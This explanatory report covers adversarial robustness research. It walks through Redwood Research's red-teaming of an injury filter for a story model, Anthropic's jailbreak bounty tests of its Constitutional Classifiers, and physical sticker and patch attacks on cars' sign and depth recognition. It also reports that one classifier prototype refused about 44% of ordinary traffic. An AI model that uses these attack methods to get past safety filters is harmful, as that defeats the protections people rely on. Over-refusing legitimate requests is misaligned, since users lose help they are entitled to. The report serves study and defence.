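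Average robust accuracy can hide poor performance on a particular class. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely between the ten CIFAR-10 classes and was especially low for deer. A carmaker would want to know if its model had a similar weakness on stop signs. The same study also found that most models trained against attacks with a per-pixel limit had confidence scores below their actual accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. Rescaling the confidence scores removes much of the gap, but a buyer who replaces an ordinary model with a robust one and keeps the old alarm threshold could get a very different mix of false alarms and missed detections.

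The score doesn't measure how likely a product is to fail in use. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment, because real threats may not resemble the ones they test. A carmaker would need to repeat the attack on its own camera images, add the changes that weather and vandals produce, and compare the result with an ordinary version of the same network. These scores are even less useful to a lender, who needs benchmarks designed for financial records, because a limit on pixel changes doesn't show which entries in a loan application a borrower could falsify.

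## A language-model filter trained to catch every injury

The image benchmarks limit how far an attacker may change a picture. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, tried adversarial training without such a limit. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes a filter for a story-writing model. The filter was meant to block every sentence in which somebody gets hurt, whatever text an attacker supplied.

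A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. The model had 2.7 billion weights, and the group had trained it further on fan fiction. A classifier about a ninth of that size then scored the new sentence from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that an injury was more likely. If the score exceeded a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the model generated another. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

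The researchers used injuries in fiction to represent the catastrophic failures that a future AI system might cause. Fictional injuries harm nobody, so the researchers could let the system fail thousands of times and study the results. Most readers can recognise an injury, and fairly small models can learn the task reasonably well. No program can check the answers reliably, but the group saw this as an advantage. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability* (2022), the lead author, Daniel Ziegler, said that researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to use it far more often than anyone could consult people about a real danger.

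### Three rounds of attacks

The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 snippets, each with three sentences from a story and a proposed fourth. Contractors labelled about 10% as injurious. When a contractor was unsure, the researchers counted the snippet as injurious to make the classifier cautious. They then attacked the classifier in three ways.

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand and checked the classifier's score as they went. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed that it described an injury. This added 1,492 snippets to the training data.
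2. GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased the handwritten snippets. The researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted and asked people to label them, which is quicker than writing new ones. This added 12,514 snippets, of which 21% described injuries.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

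After each round, the group trained a new classifier on all the data collected, including the snippets that had turned out to be harmless. They removed one ordinary snippet for each one they added, so any improvement had to come from harder examples, not a larger training set.

### How the threshold trades good text against missed injuries

The contractors had to get a score below 0.05, but the finished system used a threshold of about 0.002. A sentence with a score of 0.01 would pass at the first threshold and fail at the second. The lower threshold catches injuries that the classifier gives a low score, such as a death that the dialogue only implies, but it also produces more false positives.

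To find out how strict the filter could be, the researchers asked people to compare sentences from the filtered system with unfiltered ones. A preference rate of 50% would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that the rate was above 48%. With the final classifier, people preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, counting ties as half.

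The final classifier wrongly rejected 24.5% of harmless sentences in a test on ordinary stories. Only 2.4% of the test sentences described an injury, so it rejected about ten harmless sentences for every one that did. Readers hardly noticed, because the generator wrote another sentence each time. In use, the system rejected 50% to 60% of proposals, so an acceptable sentence took two to two and a half attempts on average. It stopped after 100 failed attempts, which happened with 13 of 5,000 story openings.

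Few high-stakes systems can try again so easily. A bank that wrongly rejected a quarter of genuine card payments would soon lose customers. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of their system's reliability to the strict threshold, and said other text-generation tasks might not allow one.

### What adversarial training changed

The researchers tested each classifier on 100,033 new snippets from ordinary stories, of which 2,447 described injuries. The classifier missed two of these both before and after adversarial training. The researchers estimated that about 0.003% of the sentences reaching the reader would still describe an injury with the first classifier and 0.002% with the last, a difference well within the margin of error. The rate without a filter was 2.4%, so nearly all the improvement came from ordinary training and the strict threshold.

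The test was too small to detect a modest benefit. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%. The contractors had to label about 50,000 snippets for each miss they found, so a much larger test would have been expensive.

Adversarial training made deliberate attacks slower. The researchers measured the average time contractors took to find an injurious snippet that the classifier accepted.

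| Contractors' equipment | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

*Average time per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, both with and without the tool. But contractors with the tool broke the final classifier in 26 minutes, while those without it had needed 20 minutes to break the first one. An attacker who acquired a better tool could therefore cancel most of the gain from training.

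The final classifier also caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions. Snippets that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder, though the evidence is weak because a single researcher rated only ten snippets per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst snippet that fooled the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final one only implied that somebody's father had died.

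### Why a longer search does not mean there is nothing to find

At 26 minutes per failure, a hundred people working an eight-hour day would find more than 1,800 failures. An attacker may need only one, and can share it with others. Time to failure measures how much work an attack takes, much as a safe's burglary rating is the number of minutes it should withstand a person with tools. The delay is useful if a guard is likely to arrive in time, but much less so if nobody is watching or a single failure would be catastrophic.

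Time to failure, like robust accuracy, depends on who is attacking and how. Redwood's contractors tended to produce borderline cases, especially against the later classifiers. When the researchers used the same tool, they found more blatant failures, partly because they searched differently.

Time to failure is still useful for comparing two defences if similar people attack both under the same conditions. It can reveal a difference that random testing would miss, as it did here, but not how many failures remain.

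### Redwood's reassessment

Ziegler told Filan in August 2022 that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The group had hoped for "many nines of reliability", such as a 99.9999% success rate. The following month, under the username dmz (2022), he published a franker account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the project "fell well short" of its target, that the group's first announcement had been too positive, and that the group regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had accomplished.

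Meanwhile, a colleague used the rewriting tool to look for worse failures. In about 40 minutes he produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and the character dies instantly. The classifier scored it 0.001, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. This failure is more informative about the filter than the doubled search times, because the filter was meant to stop exactly this kind of plain description of a violent death.

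dmz offers several explanations. The contractors' instructions were to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged borderline cases, so the classifier never trained on the worst failures. The group also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. Contractors could therefore keep repeating a tactic that worked, and the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of those attacks without getting better at recognising injuries in general.

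The classifier was probably too small as well. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation snippets harmless, although most of them described injuries. A larger model might have done better, but the group doubted that this would have taught them much about the dangers they cared about. Their classifier could fail because it misunderstood a sentence, whereas they were more worried about capable systems that cause harm through skilled action. They wanted future experiments to involve failures of that kind.

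The researchers did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work, because their own choices might explain the poor result. That is reasonable, but the project also provided little evidence that the method can reach very high reliability.

### Filters for deployed language models

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported using a similar approach on a much larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks users' requests, and the other checks the model's answers as it produces them. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and language models used it to generate examples of both. Other automated steps varied the examples and produced simulated attacks. The team also added many harmless requests so that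 the classifiers would learn what to let through.

The tests concerned jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works for the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. It is especially dangerous because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

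The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none submitted a strategy that got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Redwood's generator could replace a rejected sentence, but a person with a legitimate question would have received only a refusal.

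A later version, which targeted chemical weapons, was far less restrictive. In an automated test, the guarded model blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which could be due to chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers and more training data generally improved results, which fits Redwood's suspicion that its own classifier was too small.

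The automated test included kinds of attack that were not in the training data, but nobody adjusted those attacks in response to the classifiers' decisions. Anthropic therefore invited the public to try to break the classifiers in February 2025. According to Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

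Anthropic points out that the participants had an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough, and that a real attacker would not have one. The company also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test. In normal operation, it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the filter and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness. Holding off an attack for a few days would then be more valuable, if the company noticed the attack in time.

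Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* lists the added computation and extra refusals as drawbacks of the first system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which judges each answer together with the request that led to it. A classifier that needs very little computation checks all traffic by reading the guarded model's internal signals, and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The team compared this production system with a version of the older design and two intermediate systems. They counted a serious failure whenever one attack strategy got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

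| System | Serious failures found | Attack attempts | Failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

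The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. The production system also refused only 0.05% of requests during a month of real traffic, and some of those may have been genuine attacks, so the rate of false refusals could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and the improvement over that figure is much smaller.

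The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to discover. If the system had been no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average. Assuming that failures occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none would still have been about 12%.

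The results also depended on who the attackers were. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version. Expert testers outside the programme found some, but only with considerable effort and automated tools.

Government testers have seen a similar pattern across developers. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), the UK government said that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but that every system they tested was still vulnerable.

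## Traffic signs: laboratory attacks tested on commercial cars

The language-model filter received the contractors' attacks exactly as typed, but an attacker who alters a road sign has less control over what the classifier receives. The camera's distance and angle to the sign change, the light varies, and a printer may not reproduce the chosen colours. The attacker also can't change the background, whereas the image benchmarks allow a small change to every pixel. But a sticker can turn a white area black, a far larger change than those benchmarks permit.

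Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real American stop sign. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti and to make a classifier misidentify the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The classifier made this mistake in every photograph taken from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The group then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a smartphone mounted on the car, and tested every tenth frame. The classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of those frames, although it correctly identified a stop sign without stickers in every frame.

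The researchers tested a classifier they had built themselves, not one from a car on sale. They trained it on 17 common American signs and knew all its weights. It classified 91% of ordinary test images correctly. They also cropped each frame by hand around the sign. With a less careful crop, the classifier reported the speed limit only 70% of the time on average, though it still gave some wrong answer 90% of the time. A second classifier, which they had trained mostly on German signs, made the intended mistake in 87.5% of the frames from its own drive-by test.

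A car has to find a sign before it can classify it. Object detectors do both at once, drawing a box around each object they recognise in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that the attack by Eykholt's group did not work on these detectors. The group answered that an improved version did fool a detector, but that detector was also a research model.

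### Published attacks on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, carried out the first large-scale test of physical adversarial attacks on commercial sign recognition systems. They tested attacks from earlier academic work, some meant to hide a real sign and others to make the car detect a sign that was not there. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular cars, but they did not work reliably on other cars and signs. Overall success was much lower than the earlier research had suggested.

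Wang and colleagues traced part of the difference to spatial memorization, a feature common in commercial systems. Once such a system detects a sign, it stores the sign and treats it as present even if the detector misses it in later frames. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent detection during the car's whole approach, while a brief success may be enough to make a false sign appear.

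Suppose the camera takes ten usable frames of a sign, and the attack fools the detector in each frame with probability p, independently of the others. If the system stores a sign after one detection, an attack that hides a sign must succeed in all ten frames, which has probability p¹⁰. A false sign must be detected in at least one frame, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. If a more cautious system requires three detections, the hiding attack must succeed in at least eight frames and the false sign must be detected in at least three.

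| Chance of fooling the detector in one frame | Hiding a sign, stored after one detection | False sign, stored after one detection | Hiding a sign, stored after three detections | False sign, stored after three detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 65% | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| 85% | 20% | over 99.9% | 82% | over 99.9% |

*Illustrative calculation for ten independent frames.*

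Most research papers report the share of frames in which the attack fools the detector, which corresponds to the first column. If a car stores signs after one detection, an attack that succeeds in 50% of frames will almost never hide a real sign but will almost always make a false one appear. Both results differ from the published figure by about 50 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that real attacks can show discrepancies of about that size, and that the gap between hiding and appearing attacks can exceed 93 points.

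In the table, waiting for three detections makes a weak false sign much less likely to succeed, but it raises the success rate of a strong hiding attack from 20% to 82%. A manufacturer that tunes the system against one kind of attack may therefore weaken it against the other.

A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so real frames are not independent. This means that hiding a sign is easier than the table suggests, and making a false sign appear is harder. The distance at which the attack works also matters. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) fixed a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on an undefended detector until the car was 12 metres away. It then succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames closer than that. A car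 with spatial memorization would probably have stored the sign before the patch took effect.

Memory protects a fast car less because the car gets fewer frames of the sign. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a car began to brake once it had detected a stop sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely from every speed between 20 and 40 km/h. With a patch on the sign, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h it missed more than half, even when the researchers slightly weakened the patch by matching its brightness more closely to the surroundings.

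Another model in the same car may also find a sign that the detector misses. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a road test in which a car approached a printed, altered stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model, which traces the outline of each object, still found it. Such a disagreement between models can warn of an attack. However, the alteration targeted only the detector, and an attacker who knew about both models could try to fool them together.

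### False signs that work on more than one car

Spatial memorization cannot explain all of the results on commercial cars. In the study by Wang and colleagues, none of the attacks fooled one car that lacked it, while some fooled another car that had it. The cars probably use different detectors. The researchers who designed the attacks had no access to these detectors, so they relied on a sign designed to fool one detector also fooling another.

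Older attacks often failed against detectors they were not built for. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares attacks in simulated scenes. One earlier false stop sign fooled the detector it was built for 98.6% of the time, but fooled seven other detectors only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time. The paper's own false signs, made with an image generator, fooled all eight detectors an average of 82.7% of the time.

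The same researchers then tested false signs on two production cars from leading brands. Each car drove past a poster ten times in each scenario while an experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children crossing sign in 97% of the runs. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the false signs were real. These results are stronger evidence of a practical threat than the 2017 experiment, and they fit the calculation above, since all the attacks made signs appear. But two cars are a small sample, and a symbol on the dashboard does not show that a car would brake.

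Filters that search the image for suspicious patches offered little protection in that study. The filter that reduced the attack's success rate most cut it to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs.

### What training on patches improves

Adversarial training for road signs usually means pasting patches onto training photographs, adjusting the patches to fool the current detector, and training the detector to find the objects anyway. Wu and colleagues trained a detector on stop signs with patches, then tested it on attacks against stop signs and other objects. They had a motive to look for weaknesses in adversarial training because they were promoting a rival defence. Their defence generates several new versions of the detector for each frame so that an attacker has no fixed target.

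| Object under attack | Attack success, ordinary detector | Attack success after training on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (four kinds of patch) | 38–85% | 9–19% |
| Traffic light (two kinds) | 44–73% | 23–48% |
| Car (two kinds) | 87–91% | 50–61% |
| Person (two kinds) | 59–69% | 65–68% |

*Share of images in which the detector missed, mislabelled or badly misplaced the object, with patches added digitally.*

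Training worked well for stop signs and partly carried over to cars and traffic lights, but not to pedestrians. It also slightly lowered the detector's average precision on unaltered photographs, from 56.2 to 53.9 out of 100. This score falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there. The trained detector did worse than Wu and colleagues' own defence when the attack was a faint see-through overlay covering the whole stop sign.

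The gain on stop signs persisted in the outdoor test. Against the printed patch, the trained detector performed about as well as the rival defence, which limited the attack's success to between 2.5% and 5.8% of frames. This result supports adversarial training when the attack resembles the one used in training. It is weaker evidence about attackers who know of the defence, because the patches in the table were designed to fool the ordinary detector. A patch designed against the trained detector would probably succeed more often.

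In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran this harder test, designing each attack against the defended detector itself. They worked mainly on detecting people, so their results apply only indirectly to signs. The attacks were a patch and two printed clothing patterns that cover most of the body. They trained detectors on patches, on small changes to every pixel of the image, and on both together.

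| Training | Score against a patch | Score against repeating clothing pattern | Score against camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Small changes to every pixel | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Both | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Both, with patches placed where the detector is most sensitive | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

*Average precision out of 100 for one type of detector. Li and colleagues give two figures for the final model on the repeating pattern.*

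Training on patches alone failed against the clothing and did not even help against a patch designed for the trained detector. More surprisingly, training on faint pixel changes gave some protection against bold patterns that it had never covered. Ten defences of other kinds scored no more than 6 against either clothing pattern. But the benefit was unreliable. On a detector with a different architecture, training on faint pixel changes alone scored almost zero against both clothing patterns, and the full method scored 56.8 against the camouflage but only 16.8 against the repeating pattern.

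Li and colleagues' physical evidence consists of four videos of people wearing the printed clothing. The trained detector found them in most frames, while the ordinary one often missed them. The group argued that digital tests are enough because printing errors and poor light make an attack weaker in practice. Real conditions may weaken an attack, but they can also weaken a defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a small trial with a printed patch and 540 frames from a phone camera. Most defences that had worked digitally still worked, but one of the better ones in the digital tests fell behind many of the others because it mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. A carmaker would have to test both the attack and the defended system outdoors.

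### A guarantee against one small sticker

Tests like these can always miss a better patch. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, instead sought robustness certificates for German traffic signs. Their threat model allows one square patch, with any pattern and in any position, covering 2.4% of the image. They used an existing defence called PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with black squares, or masks:

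1. The defence classifies the image 36 times, each time with a mask in a different position. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one must cover the whole patch.
2. If all 36 answers agree, the defence returns that answer.
3. If some masks give a minority answer, the defence adds a second mask to each of those images, trying every position in turn. It accepts a minority answer only if the answer stays the same throughout. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

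A certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that covers it gives the correct label, and that label stays the same whatever second mask the defence adds. A wrong minority label changes to the correct one under whichever second mask covers the patch. The defence therefore returns the correct label whatever the patch looks like.

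This defence certified at most 4.8% of test images with an ordinary classifier. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues retrained the classifier on signs with two masks, choosing masks near the centre more often than random selection would. The share of certified images rose to 60.0%, while the defence's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The retraining concentrated on the region where the classifier failed most, but it was not adversarial training in the strict sense because nobody searched for the worst masks for each image.

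When the researchers added patches designed to fool the undefended classifier, the defended system classified 85.7% of images correctly, compared with 74.6% before retraining. Its accuracy against the best possible patch is between 60.0% and 85.7%. The test used 2,000 images, and all the patches were digital. The guarantee covers only one small square, so it would not apply if an attacker put several separate stickers on a sign. Classifying a single image takes up to 666 runs of the network, which is a heavy load for a computer in a moving car.

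### Attacks on measured distance

A car that recognises every object can still misjudge how far away it is. Many robots and some driverless cars measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them:

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / shift

If a stereo camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 0.12 metres apart, a point 20 metres away shifts by 4.2 pixels between the two images, and a point 40 metres away shifts by 2.1 pixels. If the software pairs the wrong points and measures a shift about two pixels too small, an obstacle 20 metres away seems to be about 40 metres away.

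*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can deliberately cause such mismatches and control their size. On one popular commercial camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The attack also worked in simulation at speeds up to 40 km/h.

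Training on small pixel changes does not prepare a system for this attack, because both pictures can be accurate and the error arises when the software compares them. Two of the matching methods that Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested are fixed algorithms with no trained weights, so adversarial training cannot change them. Three deep-learning models had a similar weakness. The researchers found existing defences ineffective and proposed checking how closely the matched points resemble each other to detect and suppress suspicious distances.

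### Whether rare attacks justify the cost

A carmaker could object that few such attacks have been recorded on public roads. Someone who wants to cause a crash can also cover or steal a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and endangers human drivers too. If attacks stay rare, a detector that resists them but is less accurate on ordinary signs could cause more accidents than it prevents.

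The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence about future attacks. Some attacks could go unnoticed, because a driver who sees a wrong speed limit on the dashboard will probably blame an ordinary misreading. More importantly, the number of attacks depends on what people choose to do. An attacker who finds a false sign that works can print a hundred copies, and each may fool every passing car with the same software. The incentive to attack also grows as more cars act on signs without a driver to overrule them.

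The rarity of attacks is still a good reason to start with measures that reduce accuracy only slightly. A car could compare a new speed limit with the one on its map before braking, or require two models to agree that a sign is there. False signs deserve particular attention because a system that remembers signs, which protects the car when a real one is hidden, can also make a brief false detection last. The case for adversarial training would be stronger if a carmaker showed that it still helps against patches designed to fool the trained detector, in tests with the car's own cameras at normal driving speeds.

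## Driverless cars that misread the road without an attacker

A car can misread the road even when nobody has tampered with the signs or sensors. In the best-documented case, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recorded data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

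### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, travelling at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. It carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", predicted the object's path, and steered or braked if that path crossed the car's.

| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
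|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
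| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. Whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could no longer tell which way she was moving and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted a little longer, the software could measure her movement again, but it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so it still did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

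A correct label might not have been enough either. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only from their measured movement, and only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning during the pause. After the pause, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Braking could no longer prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

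Removing the pause alone would probably have made only a modest difference, because Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed to 30–35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

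The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before the point at which Uber's software had recognised the emergency. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supported the result. A standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

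The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate supervision as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked video from the operator-facing camera. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they tend to watch less closely as a system becomes more reliable.

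More robust classification could have given the software a steady pedestrian label from 5.2 seconds before impact, and so four more seconds to detect that she was crossing. Keeping her earlier positions when the label changed could also have helped, even with the same classifier. After the crash, Uber made that change and also programmed the software to account for crossings away from crosswalks. When Uber replayed the recorded sensor data, the new software labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. But Uber had made several changes at once, so the replay does not show how much of the improvement came from better classification. The replay also used a crash that the engineers had already studied.

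Better classification would not have restored the Volvo's braking or made the operator look up. Training on many examples of people pushing bicycles at night would have addressed the labeling errors more directly than training against small pixel changes, which might not have fixed them because most of the labels came from lidar.

### Waymo's closed-lane incidents in 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis drove into freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven did the same in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June, which for a driverless fleet usually means changing the software. It gave two possible causes in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The cars might have failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception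 error, or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a planning error, meaning a bad decision based on what the car has detected.

Waymo began installing a software fix on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the regulator's data. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem recurred, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, another Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

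On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later that month it issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and the second concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed the second fault in software before filing, but its remedy for closed lanes was still to keep the cars off freeways.

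Two earlier recalls point more clearly to planning errors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove past it too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. In Phoenix, by contrast, the cars did not recognise the signs for the closed ramps, according to Neowin's *waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*.

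| Incident | What the cars did | Probable error |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, 2025 | Responded to the bus, then drove on too early | Planning |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Slowed for the water but did not stop | Planning |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | Did not recognise the closure signs | Perception |
| Bay Area lane closure, May 2026 | Drove between the cones | Unclear |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Entered the closed lanes | Unclear |
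| Police holding back traffic, November 2026 | Tried to overtake the patrol cars | Unclear |

The two are hard to separate in the last case, because the car may have detected every patrol car and still not recognised that together they formed a roadblock. Answering such questions would require a record of labels and predicted paths like the one from Tempe. A more robust sign classifier might have helped in Phoenix, but it would not help with a car that detects a flood and keeps going.

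### What Waymo's mileage can establish

Waymo's crash record looks much better than these incidents might suggest. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes. Both figures depend on how Waymo itself estimated the human crash rate for similar driving. But injury crashes are common enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference over so many miles.

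The crash record is not enough to establish whether the cars drive safely near freeway construction crews. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count. Freeway closures may also account for such a small share of the miles driven that a serious weakness there would barely change the average crash rate.

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock required 275 million miles without a death, which by the 3/n rule is 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's total would fall just short even if none of those miles had involved a death. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Showing that the cars are at least twice as safe as people would take 550 million miles without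 a death.

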